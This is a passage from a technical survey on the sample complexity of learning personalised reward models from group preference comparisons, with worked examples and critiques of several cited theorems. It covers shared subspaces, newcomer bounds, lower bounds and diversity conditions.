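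Finding the best joint fit is a non-convex problem, and the bounds of Maurer and colleagues and Du and colleagues assume that the developer has solved it. Tripuraneni and colleagues showed that this matters less for numerical scores when there is enough data, because every local minimum of a regularised joint objective within a bounded region then gives a subspace close to the true one. For evenly spread groups, this requires a total of about r⁴ times the larger of M and d scores, which is 1.25 million in the running example before logarithmic factors.

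### A guarantee for comparisons

Park and colleagues proved a newcomer bound for comparisons, and they bounded suboptimality instead of the error in the weights. Their Algorithm 2 works like this:

1. Take the representation from the joint fit to the earlier groups and freeze it.
2. Choose the r coefficients, up to a maximum length, that make the newcomer's recorded choices most probable.
3. Build a confidence set of reward functions whose predicted reward gaps, on the pairs that the newcomer compared, are close to the fitted ones.
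4. Choose the pessimistic policy over this set, with reward measured relative to a reference policy.

The confidence set must allow for the inherited error as well as the coefficient error. It therefore does not shrink to a point as n₀, the number of comparisons from the newcomer, grows, and the policy stays somewhat pessimistic.

For linear features, and leaving out constants and logarithms of the sample size, their Theorem 3.2 gives

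suboptimality ≤ coverage coefficient × √( r²d/(Mn) + r²/n + (r + log(1/δ))/n₀ ).

The sum under the root has the same form as Du and colleagues' bound for a fixed newcomer. It also nearly matches Park and colleagues' bound for the earlier groups, which has log(M/δ) instead of log(1/δ) because it must hold for all M groups at once.

The theorem assumes diversity, and for linear features it again requires n to be at least of order d. It also assumes that if two representations predict nearly the same reward gaps for a diverse set of groups, one is nearly a rotation of the other. Park and colleagues prove this for linear features that vary in every direction. For neural networks it remains a strong assumption, because the match has to hold for every possible response.

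The published theorem sets n₀ equal to n. The formula above uses a separate n₀, which relies on Park and colleagues' statement that their results extend to unequal numbers of comparisons. They omit the proof for the newcomer because it repeats the one for the earlier groups.

### The running example

Suppose that M = 2,000 earlier groups each supplied n = 2,000 comparisons, for a total of 4 million, and let δ = 0.05. The inherited part of the sum under the root is

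r²d/(Mn) + r²/n = 0.00625 + 0.0125 = 0.01875.

The coefficient part is (5 + 3)/n₀, or 8/n₀, since log(1/0.05) is about 3. Learning from scratch replaces the whole sum with (1,000 + 3)/n₀. The table illustrates how the formulas behave and omits constants, coverage coefficients and logarithms of the sample size.

| Newcomer's comparisons | Inherited error | Coefficient error | Total with frozen subspace | Learning from scratch |
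|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.179 | 20 |
| 430 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0008 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 53,000 | 0.019 | 0.0002 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 200,000 | 0.019 | 0.00004 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The two kinds of error are equal at about 430 comparisons. Doubling that to 860 reduces the total error by only a quarter. Learning from scratch becomes better only after about 53,000 comparisons, which few individuals would supply, though a large organisation might.

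To lower the floor, the developer needs more data from the earlier groups. Doubling the number of groups lowers the inherited error from 0.019 to 0.016, while doubling the comparisons from each group lowers it to 0.009. Adding groups helps less because the r²/n term, which makes up two thirds of the inherited error, doesn't depend on M.

These figures are too uncertain to plan an annotation budget around. The 53,000 is where two upper bounds cross, and either bound may be loose. Tripuraneni and colleagues removed the r²/n term for Gaussian features and numerical scores. If the same could be done for comparisons, the crossing would move to about 160,000. The theorem by Du and colleagues also does not apply at the crossing, because it does not cover a newcomer who supplies far more data than each earlier group did.

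The omitted constants matter even more. In the theorem by Park and colleagues, the inherited error includes an extra copy of the exponential factor from the single-group bound. At the earlier value of 490, the inherited error would be about 9, and learning from scratch would have the better bound after only about 110 comparisons, although both bounds are far too large there to give a useful guarantee. The extra factor may well come from the method of proof. Until someone removes it, the theorem shows that the inherited error stops falling but does not show where it stops.

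### More raters, or more comparisons from each?

The formula above suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should collect many comparisons from each of a moderate number of groups, as long as the groups are diverse. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

They consider M raters chosen at random from a population, each of whom judges n pairs. For one fixed predictor of people's choices, they bound the gap between its average loss on this sample and its average loss on the whole population. When M is large, the bound is approximately

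√( 2 ln(2/δ) × (V_within/n + V_between) / M ).

V_within is the variance of the loss across a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance of the average loss across raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the contribution of V_within. If M stays fixed, the bound levels off above zero, as the newcomer bound of Maurer and colleagues does, because a few raters can be unrepresentative however many comparisons each one supplies.

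Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and the budget is 10,000 comparisons. The full version of the bound is then 0.043 if 100 raters judge 100 pairs each, and 0.006 if 10,000 raters judge one pair each. For any fixed budget, the bound is smallest when each rater judges one pair. Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as there are training examples, though they accept that this may not be feasible.

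The two pieces of advice address different problems. The bound of Barreto and colleagues concerns whether a sample represents the population, and it takes the predictor as given. It leaves out the comparisons needed to learn each rater's coefficients, and one comparison is not enough to learn five coefficients. Their second proposition covers predictors learned from the data. It adds a term for the complexity of the class of predictors, which grows with the number of raters if each one has separate coefficients. To apply the proposition to newcomers, they treat the fitting of coefficients as part of the predictor, which then needs several comparisons from a person before it can predict anything. A sensible design would therefore recruit widely but ask each rater for enough comparisons to estimate their coefficients.

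### Experiments with new users

Barreto and colleagues also built a two-stage system, which they call a reward-feature model. In the first stage, a neural network learns r features of a prompt and response, and each rater gets r coefficients. In the second, the features are frozen and logistic regression estimates a new user's coefficients. Unlike in the linear theory, the first stage trains the whole network, Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind.

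The main experiments used artificial raters. The researchers defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each property. This gives 8,192 possible raters. The model learned its features only from the raters' choices on about 61,000 training pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers then tested how well it predicted the choices of 500 raters who were not in the training data.

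Accuracy rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts. Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt the model well to a new rater, and with 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the population became more divided. These results are better than parameter counting would suggest, since the model fit at least 32 coefficients to 30 comparisons. One likely reason is that the artificial raters never chose at random, so each of their comparisons was more informative than a noisy human one. Because each new rater supplied so few comparisons, the experiments provide little evidence about when the inherited error would dominate.

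A comparison using ten examples from each new rater shows why the first stage needs rater identities. The reward-feature model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on data merged across raters and refitted only its last layer for each new rater. This did no better than leaving the ordinary model unchanged, which suggests that features learned from merged data had lost much of what distinguished the raters. Larger non-linear models of each rater also did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for ten examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models from 2024, performed at chance when given the ten examples in a prompt, but much stronger models have since replaced both.

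The researchers also used the adapted rewards to choose responses. For each test prompt, they generated 40 candidates with two larger Gemma models, and each reward model selected the candidate it scored highest. New raters preferred the reward-feature model's selection to the ordinary model's more often than the reverse, and this advantage grew with the number of candidates.

The final test replaced raters with existing reward models trained on human preferences, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. The researchers held out one reward model at a time, trained on the rest, and adapted to the held-out one with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat both the ordinary reward model and its refitted version in most cases. However, there were only seven or nine training raters, each reflecting an average over many people. The researchers had also removed every example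 on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result applies to prompts that divide the raters and probably overstates the gain on ordinary prompts.

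## Lower bounds on what each group must supply

The bounds so far give a number of comparisons that is enough, but showing how many are necessary takes a lower bound, which is an error that every method must incur on at least one problem. Parameter counting suggests that each group must supply enough comparisons to estimate its own r coefficients, however many groups there are.

### The cost of a group's own coefficients

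Zhong and colleagues and Park and colleagues proved lower bounds of the same form. Let C be the largest coverage coefficient that the problem allows, with C at least 2, r above 6 and n at least of order rC². Then every method has some problem on which

suboptimality ≥ constant × C√(r/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons from one group, not the total, and neither d nor M appears. Zhong and colleagues bound the Nash welfare of one policy for all the groups, while Park and colleagues bound the reward each group gets from its own policy.

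The running example has r = 5, just below the minimum the theorems require, but it still illustrates the scaling. Bringing r/n down to 0.01 takes 500 comparisons from each group. Parameter counting gave 750 per group for the same target with 2,000 groups, so 500 of those 750 would still be needed however many more groups were recruited.

Both proofs adapt the single-group argument of Zhu and colleagues, which builds a family of problems that can barely be distinguished using the data. Zhong and colleagues' version has r/3 prompts, each with three responses: a reference with reward 0, a safe response with a known positive reward, and an uncertain response whose reward is Δ above or below the safe one's. The group compares the safe and uncertain responses with the reference, but only a fraction 2/C² of its comparisons involve the uncertain one. To find a good policy, the learner must determine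 for each prompt whether the uncertain response is better than the safe one.

The proof sets Δ = C√(r/(3n)), which is small enough that the comparisons leave doubt about which response is better. With r = 9, C = 2 and n = 900, Δ is about 0.115, and each of the three prompts gets 300 comparisons, 150 of which involve the uncertain response. That response beats the reference 53% of the time if it is worse and 58% of the time if it is better, so the developer expects either 79 or 88 wins out of 150. The standard deviation of that count is about 6. Even with the best decision rule, the developer picks the wrong response about a quarter of the time, and each mistake gives a loss of 0.115, so the average loss is about 0.03.

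Quadrupling the number of comparisons only halves the worst-case loss, which matches the √(r/n) rate. The larger sample makes a gap of 0.115 easier to detect, but the family also contains problems with half that gap, and these are exactly as hard to settle with the larger sample as the original was with the smaller one. A larger C increases the worst-case loss because the group compares the uncertain response less often. At C = 10, only 2% of the comparisons involve it.

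### Why other groups' data cannot help

The proof by Zhong and colleagues does not settle whether data from other groups could reduce the number of comparisons each group must supply. It gives all M groups the same coefficients and the same n comparisons, including the recorded choices, so the developer has only n distinct comparisons to learn from. Zhong and colleagues say this openly, and they use independent data everywhere else. If the identical groups had supplied independent comparisons, the developer would have had Mn comparisons to estimate one set of coefficients, and the same construction would have given a lower bound of only C√(r/(Mn)).

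A short argument gives the missing bound for a group with its own policy. Suppose the developer knows the exact subspace and every other group's exact coefficients. If this group's coefficients are unrelated to the others', knowing this does not help determine them. The developer still has to estimate r unknown weights from n comparisons, and the bound for that single-group problem is C√(r/n). Real data from the other groups would be less informative than this exact knowledge, so the developer cannot do better with it.

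The argument doesn't carry over as easily to a single policy for all groups. Utilitarian welfare depends only on the average of the groups' reward weights, and independent errors partly cancel in an average. If 2,000 groups each have an independent error of similar size, the error in their average is about 1/45 of a typical group's. So with independent data, C√(r/n) may be well above the true limit for the Utilitarian objective, and much the same holds for the Nash objective when errors are small. Averaging helps less with the Egalitarian objective. If the same group is worst off under every policy, the objective is that group's value, and its own n comparisons set the limit.

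### The remaining factor of √r

The upper bound of Zhong and colleagues for joint estimation has r² + r²d/M, up to logarithms, where the lower bound has r. Even with unlimited groups, the two bounds differ by a factor of √r in suboptimality, or r in the number of comparisons. In the running example with 2,000 groups, the number of comparisons each group needs to reach the same target is 3,750 under the upper bound and 500 under the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

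The extra factor of r comes from the same diversity argument as in the newcomer bounds. Estimating each group's own coefficients leaves a squared error of about r/n, and the proof multiplies this by r in case the error reflects a tilt in the estimated subspace.

Most groups probably do better than this. As an intermediate result, Zhong and colleagues bound the squared error averaged over the groups, and that bound is of order

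r/n + rd log d/(Mn).

Once M is well above d log d (about 7,000 in the running example), the average squared error is of order r/n and the gap disappears. At least half the groups must then have a squared error at most twice the average. There is still no proof that every group does this well at once.

A developer could also use a single confidence set that limits the groups' total error. Zhong and colleagues instead build a separate set for each group, wide enough for the worst of them. The single set would be enough for the Utilitarian and Nash objectives, because the loss under both depends on the groups' average error. Their argument for pessimism would then give C√(r/n) when there are enough groups. The single set would not help with the Egalitarian objective, where one badly estimated group can decide the outcome.

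The √r gap remains for general representation functions as well as linear ones. Park and colleagues suggest that it remains only for linear ones, and that their upper bound is nearly optimal for general ones. They reason that learning the representation adds a negligible amount to the bound when there are enough users. However, the class of functions whose complexity they measure includes r coefficients for every user, and those coefficients alone add a term of order r²/n.

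Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same factor in the simpler problem of estimating the subspace from numerical scores. They proved that the sine s of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at least of order √(rd/(Mn)) in the worst case, while their estimator achieves √(r²d/(Mn)) for evenly spread groups. With 2,000 groups and 2,000 scores from each, s² is between 0.00125 and 0.00625, up to constants. Unlike the bound on coefficients, this bound requires more scores as d grows, and the groups share that requirement because it depends on the total Mn. The bound should also apply to comparisons, because a score with logistic noise becomes a Bradley–Terry comparison if the developer keeps only its sign, and discarding information cannot make the subspace easier to find.

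For numerical scores, Niu, Su and colleagues later narrowed the gap in *Collaborative Learning with Shared Linear Representations* (2024). They gave an estimator and a matching lower bound whose rate agrees with parameter counting in typical cases, and found a penalty when there are very many groups or each supplies little data. The matching bounds suggest that the extra √r in the theorems for comparisons is a weakness of the proofs, although they do not cover comparisons.

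### A claimed bound below the limit

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, claim a much larger saving. To help minority groups that supply few comparisons, they jointly estimate all groups' reward weights, requiring each group's coefficients to be non-negative and sum to 1, and then search for the policy that does best by the worst-off group. Their central lemma bounds the error in every group's reward weights by a constant times √(d/N), where N is the total number of comparisons from all groups.

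When all groups are the same size, N = Mn. The table compares the squared rates for the running example with 2,000 groups, leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage coefficients.

| Result | Squared rate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimation | d/n | 1,000/n |
| Joint estimation, guarantee for every group (Zhong and colleagues) | r²/n + r²d/(Mn) | 37.5/n |
| Joint estimation, average over groups (Zhong and colleagues) | r/n + rd/(Mn) | 7.5/n |
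| Lower bound for a group's own policy (Park and colleagues) | r/n | 5/n |
| Lemma of Mukherjee and colleagues | d/(Mn) | 0.5/n |

Parameter counting gives the same number of comparisons for merging as the last figure. By the lemma, that number is also enough to learn a separate reward function for each group.

The lemma's bound cannot be right in general. The lemma assumes that rewards are linear and bounded but sets no minimum on what a group supplies, so it should hold even for a group that supplies nothing. Such a group's coefficients don't affect the probability of the recorded choices, so the fitting procedure can assign it any coefficients. As the other groups add data, the claimed bound shrinks to zero, but this group's error does not change. The conflict is less obvious for groups with some data, but it still arises once M exceeds d/r (200 in the running example), because the lemma's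 rate then falls below the lower bound. A larger constant would not fix this, because M can keep growing while n stays fixed.

The proof is in the longer preprint by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025). It correctly starts with a separate error vector for each group and an inequality that sums over all the comparisons, with each feature difference multiplying the error vector of the group that made the comparison. The next step factors one error vector out of the sum, as though every group had the same one. If they did, the lemma would follow from the single-group bound of Zhu and colleagues with N comparisons.

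Keeping the vectors separate gives a bound on the average error across groups, like the one Zhong and colleagues proved. Bounding a particular group's error also requires a diversity condition, which the lemma doesn't have, and comparisons from that group. For a group with n_m comparisons, the missing term in the squared error is of order r/n_m. The error from estimating the subspace is also larger than d/N, by a factor of about r² in the proved bounds.

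The published lemma has the same bound as the preprint's. The conference record for Mukherjee and colleagues, dated 14 March 2026, shows no correction.

### What depends on the lemma

Both of the paper's main theorems use it. Theorem 1 in the published version (Theorem 3.4 in the preprint) compares joint with separate estimation for a given group. If the two methods choose different policies, the advantage of joint estimation is supposed to be at least

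ρξ − 2η × (a coverage term).

Here ρ is the probability of the rarest prompt, η is the error bound from the lemma, and ξ describes how far apart the rewards of different responses must be on at least one prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the subtracted term vanishes as N grows, leaving a fixed advantage. But when r/n_m is restored to η², the term does not vanish for a group whose own sample stays small, and the theorem is meant for small groups.

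The other term has a separate problem because ξ is a minimum over all the reward functions the model allows, including the one that gives every response a reward of zero. Under that function no two responses differ in reward, so ξ is zero and the assumption that it is positive cannot hold. The theorem would guarantee no advantage even if the lemma were true. Excluding reward functions close to zero might fix this problem.

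Theorem 2 (4.2 in the preprint) gives a number of comparisons that suffices for the max-min objective, which is the Egalitarian objective with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When the gap Δ_min is large, this number includes a term proportional to 1/Δ_min⁴, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to the need to identify the worst-off group. Δ_min is the smallest difference in entropy (how spread out a policy's choices are) between the worst-off group's policy and any other group's. Each group's policy is the one that would suit that group on its own, and it weights the starting model's probability for each response by the exponential of the ratio of the group's reward to the penalty's strength.

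The proof relies on the lemma to bound how far each group's estimated policy is from its true one. Without the lemma, the requirement can't be stated in terms of N alone, because each group whose entropy matters must supply enough comparisons itself. The fourth power in 1/Δ_min⁴ is also an artefact of the proof, which bounds a divergence between the estimated and true policies by a multiple of the reward error. For small errors, this divergence is proportional to the square of the reward error. Since the error in the entropy grows roughly as the square root of the divergence, using the tighter relation would replace 1/Δ_min⁴ with about 1/Δ_min², apart from logarithms.

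A more basic difficulty is that entropy does not identify the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues state as a lemma that the group with the lowest reward always has the policy with the highest entropy. For a counterexample, suppose the starting model gives two responses to a prompt equally often. One group assigns both a reward of 0, and another assigns them −1 and −3. The second group is worse off under every policy, but the first group's policy has the higher entropy because that group is indifferent between the responses. The proof wrongly drops a normalising constant that differs between groups.

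The developer does not need extra comparisons to identify the worst-off group. If the developer knows every group's value to within ε, then the lowest estimated value is within ε of the true lowest value, whichever group it belongs to. Mistaking one group for another that is almost as badly off therefore makes little difference. Zhong and colleagues use this fact to prove the same rate for the Egalitarian objective as for the other two, and their bound does not depend on the gap between groups. The approach in *SharedRep-RLHF* may still help minorities in practice, but experiments would have to test that.

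### Groups with fewer than d comparisons

The lower bound allows groups to supply far fewer than d comparisons, but the upper bound for joint estimation does not cover that case. Zhong and colleagues require n to be well above d + log(M/δ), so in the running example their theorem does not apply at the 500 comparisons that the lower bound allows. Their simulations do not test the case either, since d is 24 and every group supplies at least 150 comparisons.

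The requirement enters at the start of the proof, where Zhong and colleagues need each group's own covariance matrix Σₘ to be within 10% of the true covariance in every direction. A group with 500 comparisons in a 1,000-dimensional space can't meet this condition, because there are at least 500 directions in which none of its pairs differ. The proof's use of this condition doesn't show that the problem itself requires it.

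Counting equations shows why fewer might be enough. Suppose each group compares ten pairs, repeating each comparison until the developer knows the pair's reward gap exactly. For any proposed five-dimensional subspace, the developer must choose five coefficients per group to match that group's ten gaps. Five of the equations determine the coefficients, and the other five test the subspace. A five-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space takes r(d − r) = 4,975 numbers to describe, so 995 groups would supply as many tests as there are unknowns, even though each group's ten gaps are far too few to determine its 1,000 weights alone.

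For numerical scores, there are proofs as well as the count. The estimator by Tripuraneni and colleagues needs many scores in total but only a few from each group. *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* (Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method that alternates between fitting the coefficients with the subspace fixed and fitting the subspace with the coefficients fixed. For a fixed r, the number of scores per group needs to grow only as log d, and slowly with the number of groups, for the method to reach nearly the best possible error.

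Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*. As in PAL, users have ideal points and share an unknown distance metric, but there are no prototypes. They prove that if each user makes fewer than order d comparisons, the data can reveal nothing about the shared metric, even with infinitely many users.

The first part of PAL's formula for the reward gap depends on the shared metric S. Without prototypes, the second part is X·v, where v is a list of d numbers that depends on the user's ideal point. Replacing S with another valid metric changes the first part of each reward gap. If the user has compared no more than d pairs, and their feature differences are linearly independent, some v changes the second part by exactly the opposite amount for every pair. The wrong metric with a different ideal point then fits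 every answer as well as the truth does. Adding more such users doesn't help the developer identify the metric, because each one adds d unknowns and at most d equations.

The number of comparisons needed depends more on how many free parameters the model gives each user or group than on what the users share. An ideal point has d free parameters, which is enough to compensate for any mistake in the shared part of the model. A group in the shared-subspace model has r, so its eleventh or twentieth comparison can reveal that the subspace is wrong. PAL has the same kind of unknown metric as the ideal-point model, but its prototypes leave each user only about K free parameters, so far fewer than d comparisons per user can be enough.

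Wang and colleagues also found a way to learn the metric without restricting the ideal points. If the items that a user compares lie in a low-dimensional subspace, only the part of the user's ideal point within that subspace affects the answers. The developer can then learn something about the metric there from a moderate number of comparisons, and can reconstruct the whole metric from enough such subspaces. This method relies on low-dimensional structure in the items, whereas joint estimation relies on it in the preferences.

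None of the results for numerical scores applies directly to comparisons, but a small change adapts the estimator by Tripuraneni and colleagues. For two comparisons by the same group, with outcomes y and y′ (each +1 or −1) and feature differences X and X′, the adapted estimator computes yy′XX′ᵀ. If the feature differences are independent Gaussian vectors with equal variance in every direction, the mean of yX points along θₘ, so the expected product is a positive multiple of θₘθₘᵀ. Averaging the products over diverse groups then gives a matrix whose r leading eigenvectors span the shared subspace.

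Two comparisons per group are therefore enough in principle, even though a group with r or fewer comparisons supplies no spare equations. A wrong subspace could fit all of those groups' answers only if each group's coefficients happened to suit the pairs it saw, and drawing the pairs at random rules this out. However, using so few comparisons per group requires an enormous number of groups. If reward weights have length 1 and are spread evenly over five directions, the weakest direction can't be distinguished from the noise in a 1,000-dimensional matrix until there are millions of groups. Collecting more comparisons from each group reduces the number of groups needed.

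A subspace found this way would help a newcomer who supplies a few hundred comparisons. It would do little for the groups that supplied two each, because two comparisons cannot determine five coefficients even if the developer knows the subspace exactly.

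## Why the groups must differ from one another

If no group uses a direction of the shared subspace, joint estimation cannot find that direction, however many comparisons the groups supply. A direction that only a few groups use is harder to find than one that many use.

### The condition

Let G be the average over the groups of the r × r matrix αₘαₘᵀ. For any direction v of length 1 in the shared subspace, vᵀGv is the average of (αₘ·v)², which measures how strongly the groups as a whole use that direction. The largest value over all directions is G's largest singular value, σ₁, and the smallest value is its smallest singular value, which is the ν of the earlier bounds. Zhong and colleagues assume that

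ν > 0 and κ = σ₁/ν ≤ a constant.

The ratio κ is the condition number, which equals 1 when the groups use every direction equally. Park and colleagues instead set a lower bound on the weakest direction, ν ≥ c/r for some constant c.

The first assumption implies the second. The singular values of G sum to the average squared length of the groups' coefficients, which is about 1, so if none of them exceeds κν, then ν is at least about 1/(rκ). The converse fails when r is large. For example, if one direction has strength 1/2 and the others share the remaining 1/2 equally, then ν is about 1/(2r), which satisfies Park and colleagues' assumption, but κ is r − 1.

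Neither version requires every pair of groups to differ. If half the groups care only about accuracy and the other half only about tone, the groups are perfectly diverse, even though each has many exact copies. Disagreement doesn't guarantee diversity either. A group that wants long answers and a group that wants short ones have opposite coefficients, α and −α, which contribute the same matrix to G, so together the two groups reveal only one direction.

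For nonlinear representations, *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) measures the difference between an estimated representation and the true one both on average over the training tasks and in the worst case over all tasks of interest. It defines the training tasks as diverse if a small average difference guarantees a small worst-case difference.

### One group with an unusual taste

Suppose r = 2 and there are 100 groups. Of these, 99 care only about accuracy, with coefficients (1, 0), and one cares equally about accuracy and tone, with coefficients (1, 1). The strength of the accuracy direction is then about 1, while ν is about 0.01 and κ is about 100.

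Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, worked out what a weak direction costs. Their rate covers comparisons whose feature differences are Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. If s is the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces, then up to constants the best achievable worst-case error is

s = √( d/(νMn) ) + √( d/(ν²Mn²) ),

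or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table uses d = 1,000 and n = 2,000 and adds the squares of the two terms.

| Groups | ν | First term squared | Second term squared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accuracy only, 50 tone only | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 99 accuracy only, 1 both | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| 1,999 accuracy only, 1 both | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9,999 accuracy only, 1 both | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 (capped) |

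The tone group's comparisons alone would give d/n = 0.5. Adding accuracy groups never lowers the first term below that, because each new group raises M and lowers ν in proportion, and the developer still learns the tone direction almost entirely from the tone group.

The second term grows with M, since every extra group adds noise and no information about tone. This doesn't prove that extra groups do harm here, because the matching lower bound is for the hardest population with a given ν, and a developer who knew which group was unusual could fit it separately. The accuracy groups lose little, because their reward weights lie along the direction that every group helps to estimate. The estimation error mainly hurts the tone group and any newcomer who cares about tone.

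The method behind the upper bound and the estimator that needs only two comparisons per group both rely on yX pointing along θₘ on average. The method averages yX over each group's comparisons, stacks the M averages and keeps the r leading directions. Earlier bounds had an extra factor of κ in the squared first term, which would raise it from 0.5 to about 50 for the 100 groups.

For evenly spread groups, ν is about 1/r and s² is of order rd/(Mn), provided n exceeds r. This matches the lower bound that Tripuraneni and colleagues proved for numerical scores, so the extra factor of r in their upper bound is unnecessary, at least for Gaussian features. In the running example, s² is then 0.00125 up to constants, the lower end of the earlier range. The result concerns only the subspace and does not by itself remove the √r gap in the suboptimality guaranteed to every group.

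A developer who can choose whom to ask can also increase diversity that way. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) shows that a learner can restore diversity by adaptively choosing which task to sample next. In the example with 100 groups and a total budget of 200,000 comparisons, giving half the budget to the tone group raises ν, now weighted by comparisons, from 0.01 to 0.19. But that group must then supply 100,000 comparisons, as many as separate estimation would have needed to bring d/n down to 0.01. Recruiting more groups that care about tone would reduce the number each must supply.

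### Directions that change the best response

A poorly estimated direction does no harm if it never affects which response is best. Kang uses this idea to define a weaker diversity condition for personalised policies, which give each user their own response.

Kang considers a class of candidate truths. Each candidate p specifies a representation φₚ with r outputs and a coefficient vector αₘ for every user. If p is true but the developer gives each user the response that another candidate q ranks first, the average reward lost over users and prompts is the regret of q. Let g = φ_q − φₚ be the difference between the two representations, after subtracting from each its average over the responses of a reference policy. The quantity that matters is

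D(ρ) = the smallest possible average of (αₘ·g)², over users, prompts and responses.

The minimum runs over all pairs p and q for which every user's coefficients differ by at most ρ and the regret of q is at least a fixed ε₀. The condition holds if D(ρ) stays above some positive number as ρ shrinks to zero. This means that a wrong representation that would lead to wrong responses must also change the existing users' rewards noticeably, so that it can be detected from their comparisons.

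Kang's condition holds if ν > 0 for every candidate truth, with users weighted by how often they appear. It can also hold when ν = 0. For instance, if the more accurate response always wins by a wide margin, no user's comparisons need to reveal the tone direction.

Kang's main theorems concern online learning. In each round, a random user arrives with a random prompt, and the system samples responses from a policy weighted towards those it currently scores highly. The user picks one, and the system refits the representation and all the coefficients. Regret in a round is the reward lost by choosing the response that the fit ranks first, regardless of which responses the system sampled.

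Theorems 4.4 and 4.5 both assume that the class of candidates is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and fixed in advance. They also assume that the best response beats every other by at least a fixed gap, for every candidate truth and essentially every user and prompt. Under the diversity condition, total regret stays below a constant however many rounds T there are (Theorem 4.4). This is because the probability that the fit still ranks a wrong response first falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected losses add up to a finite total. If the condition fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class is at least a constant times log T (Theorem 4.5).

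### Why the offline rate is so fast

Kang also proves that when the reference policy generated the responses in a fixed dataset, the total number of comparisons needed for expected regret ε grows only as log(1/ε). Under the worst-case bound of √(r/n), the number of comparisons per group must instead grow as 1/ε².

The two results are compatible because they treat the gap differently. For example, suppose one of two responses is better by 0.5, so it wins 62% of comparisons. If the developer chooses the response that wins most of n comparisons, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at most e^(−0.03n), which is 5% at n = 100 and 0.25% at n = 200. Every further 77 comparisons cut this bound by a factor of ten.

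Kang fixes the gap in reward between the best two responses and then lets the sample size n grow. This excludes the problems used in the lower-bound proofs, where the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n so that the choice gets no easier as the sample grows. Kang's rate is therefore informative when users have clear favourites, but much less so when the best two responses are nearly tied, as they often are when both come from the same language model.

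### A condition that cannot fail

The offline theorem does not assume diversity, as Kang notes. Its proof relies on a lemma that follows from the fixed gap and the compact class alone: every candidate whose regret is at least ε₀ predicts the users' choices worse than the truth does, by at least some positive amount γ.

The lemma also affects the online results. In the appendix, Kang proves that the diversity condition holds exactly when such a positive γ exists. Since the lemma establishes that one always does, the diversity condition always holds under the two background assumptions. Theorem 4.4 therefore doesn't need it as a separate assumption, and Theorem 4.5 describes a case that never arises. The theorems don't show that diversity is necessary for the fast rates, although Kang presents it as both necessary and sufficient.

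The proof of Theorem 4.5 supports the same conclusion. It uses two candidate truths that are too similar to tell apart within log T rounds but still disagree about the best responses. If the condition could fail, such pairs could be arbitrarily similar, and the same argument would show that they can't be told apart within T rounds. Regret would then grow in proportion to T for every learner in the class.

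The condition always holds because Kang's regret counts only users who are already in the population. If none of them gives any weight to tone, an error in the tone direction cannot change any user's best response, so it adds no regret. A newcomer who cares about tone would still get poor responses, and Kang's theorems give that person no guarantee. The stronger condition of Zhong and colleagues and Park and colleagues is therefore still useful for newcomers, and for bounds that don't assume a fixed gap.

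The degree of diversity also matters for existing users, but Kang's theorems hide it in the constants. For pairs of responses, the number of comparisons from all users together that suffices for expected regret ε is

Mn = (1/c) × log(2NΔ_max/ε), with c = γ² / (128(log 2 + 2B)²).

B is the largest reward in absolute value, Δ_max = 2B, and N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class to within γ/32. If B = 1 and γ = 0.01, 1/c is about 9 million, before multiplying by the logarithm.

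The number of comparisons the theorem requires can grow quickly with the number of users. Suppose some candidate is wrong about only one of M equally frequent users. Averaging over users divides that user's extra prediction loss by M, so γ is of order 1/M and 1/c is of order M². If the class lets every user's coefficients vary freely, log N grows at least in proportion to Mr. The total is then of order M³r, or M²r per user, so going from 10 users to 100 multiplies the bound per user by about 100. Parameter counting suggests that the number per user should fall as users join. The growth may well be an artifact of the proof, but the theorem doesn't show that sharing a representation saves any comparisons.

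### Checking diversity in practice

The developer never sees the true coefficients, but can instead compute G from the fitted ones and look at its singular values, known as its spectrum. The columns of Û must first have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Otherwise these values are arbitrary, because doubling a column and halving the matching coefficients leaves every reward unchanged but divides that direction's apparent strength by four.

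A spectrum with one very small value is a useful warning, but a spectrum without one can be misleading. In the earlier population, 1,999 groups use four directions and one group uses the fifth, with 2,000 comparisons each. The fifth direction's true strength is about 1/2,000, or 0.0005. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, noise alone gives the fitted coefficients an average square of at least about 4/n = 0.002 along any direction chosen in advance.

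Joint estimation does not choose the direction in advance. It searches a 1,000-dimensional space for the direction that best fits the recorded choices, noise included. A standard approximation from random matrix theory puts the average squared coefficient along the best-fitting noise direction at

(4/n) × (1 + √(d/M))² = 0.0058.

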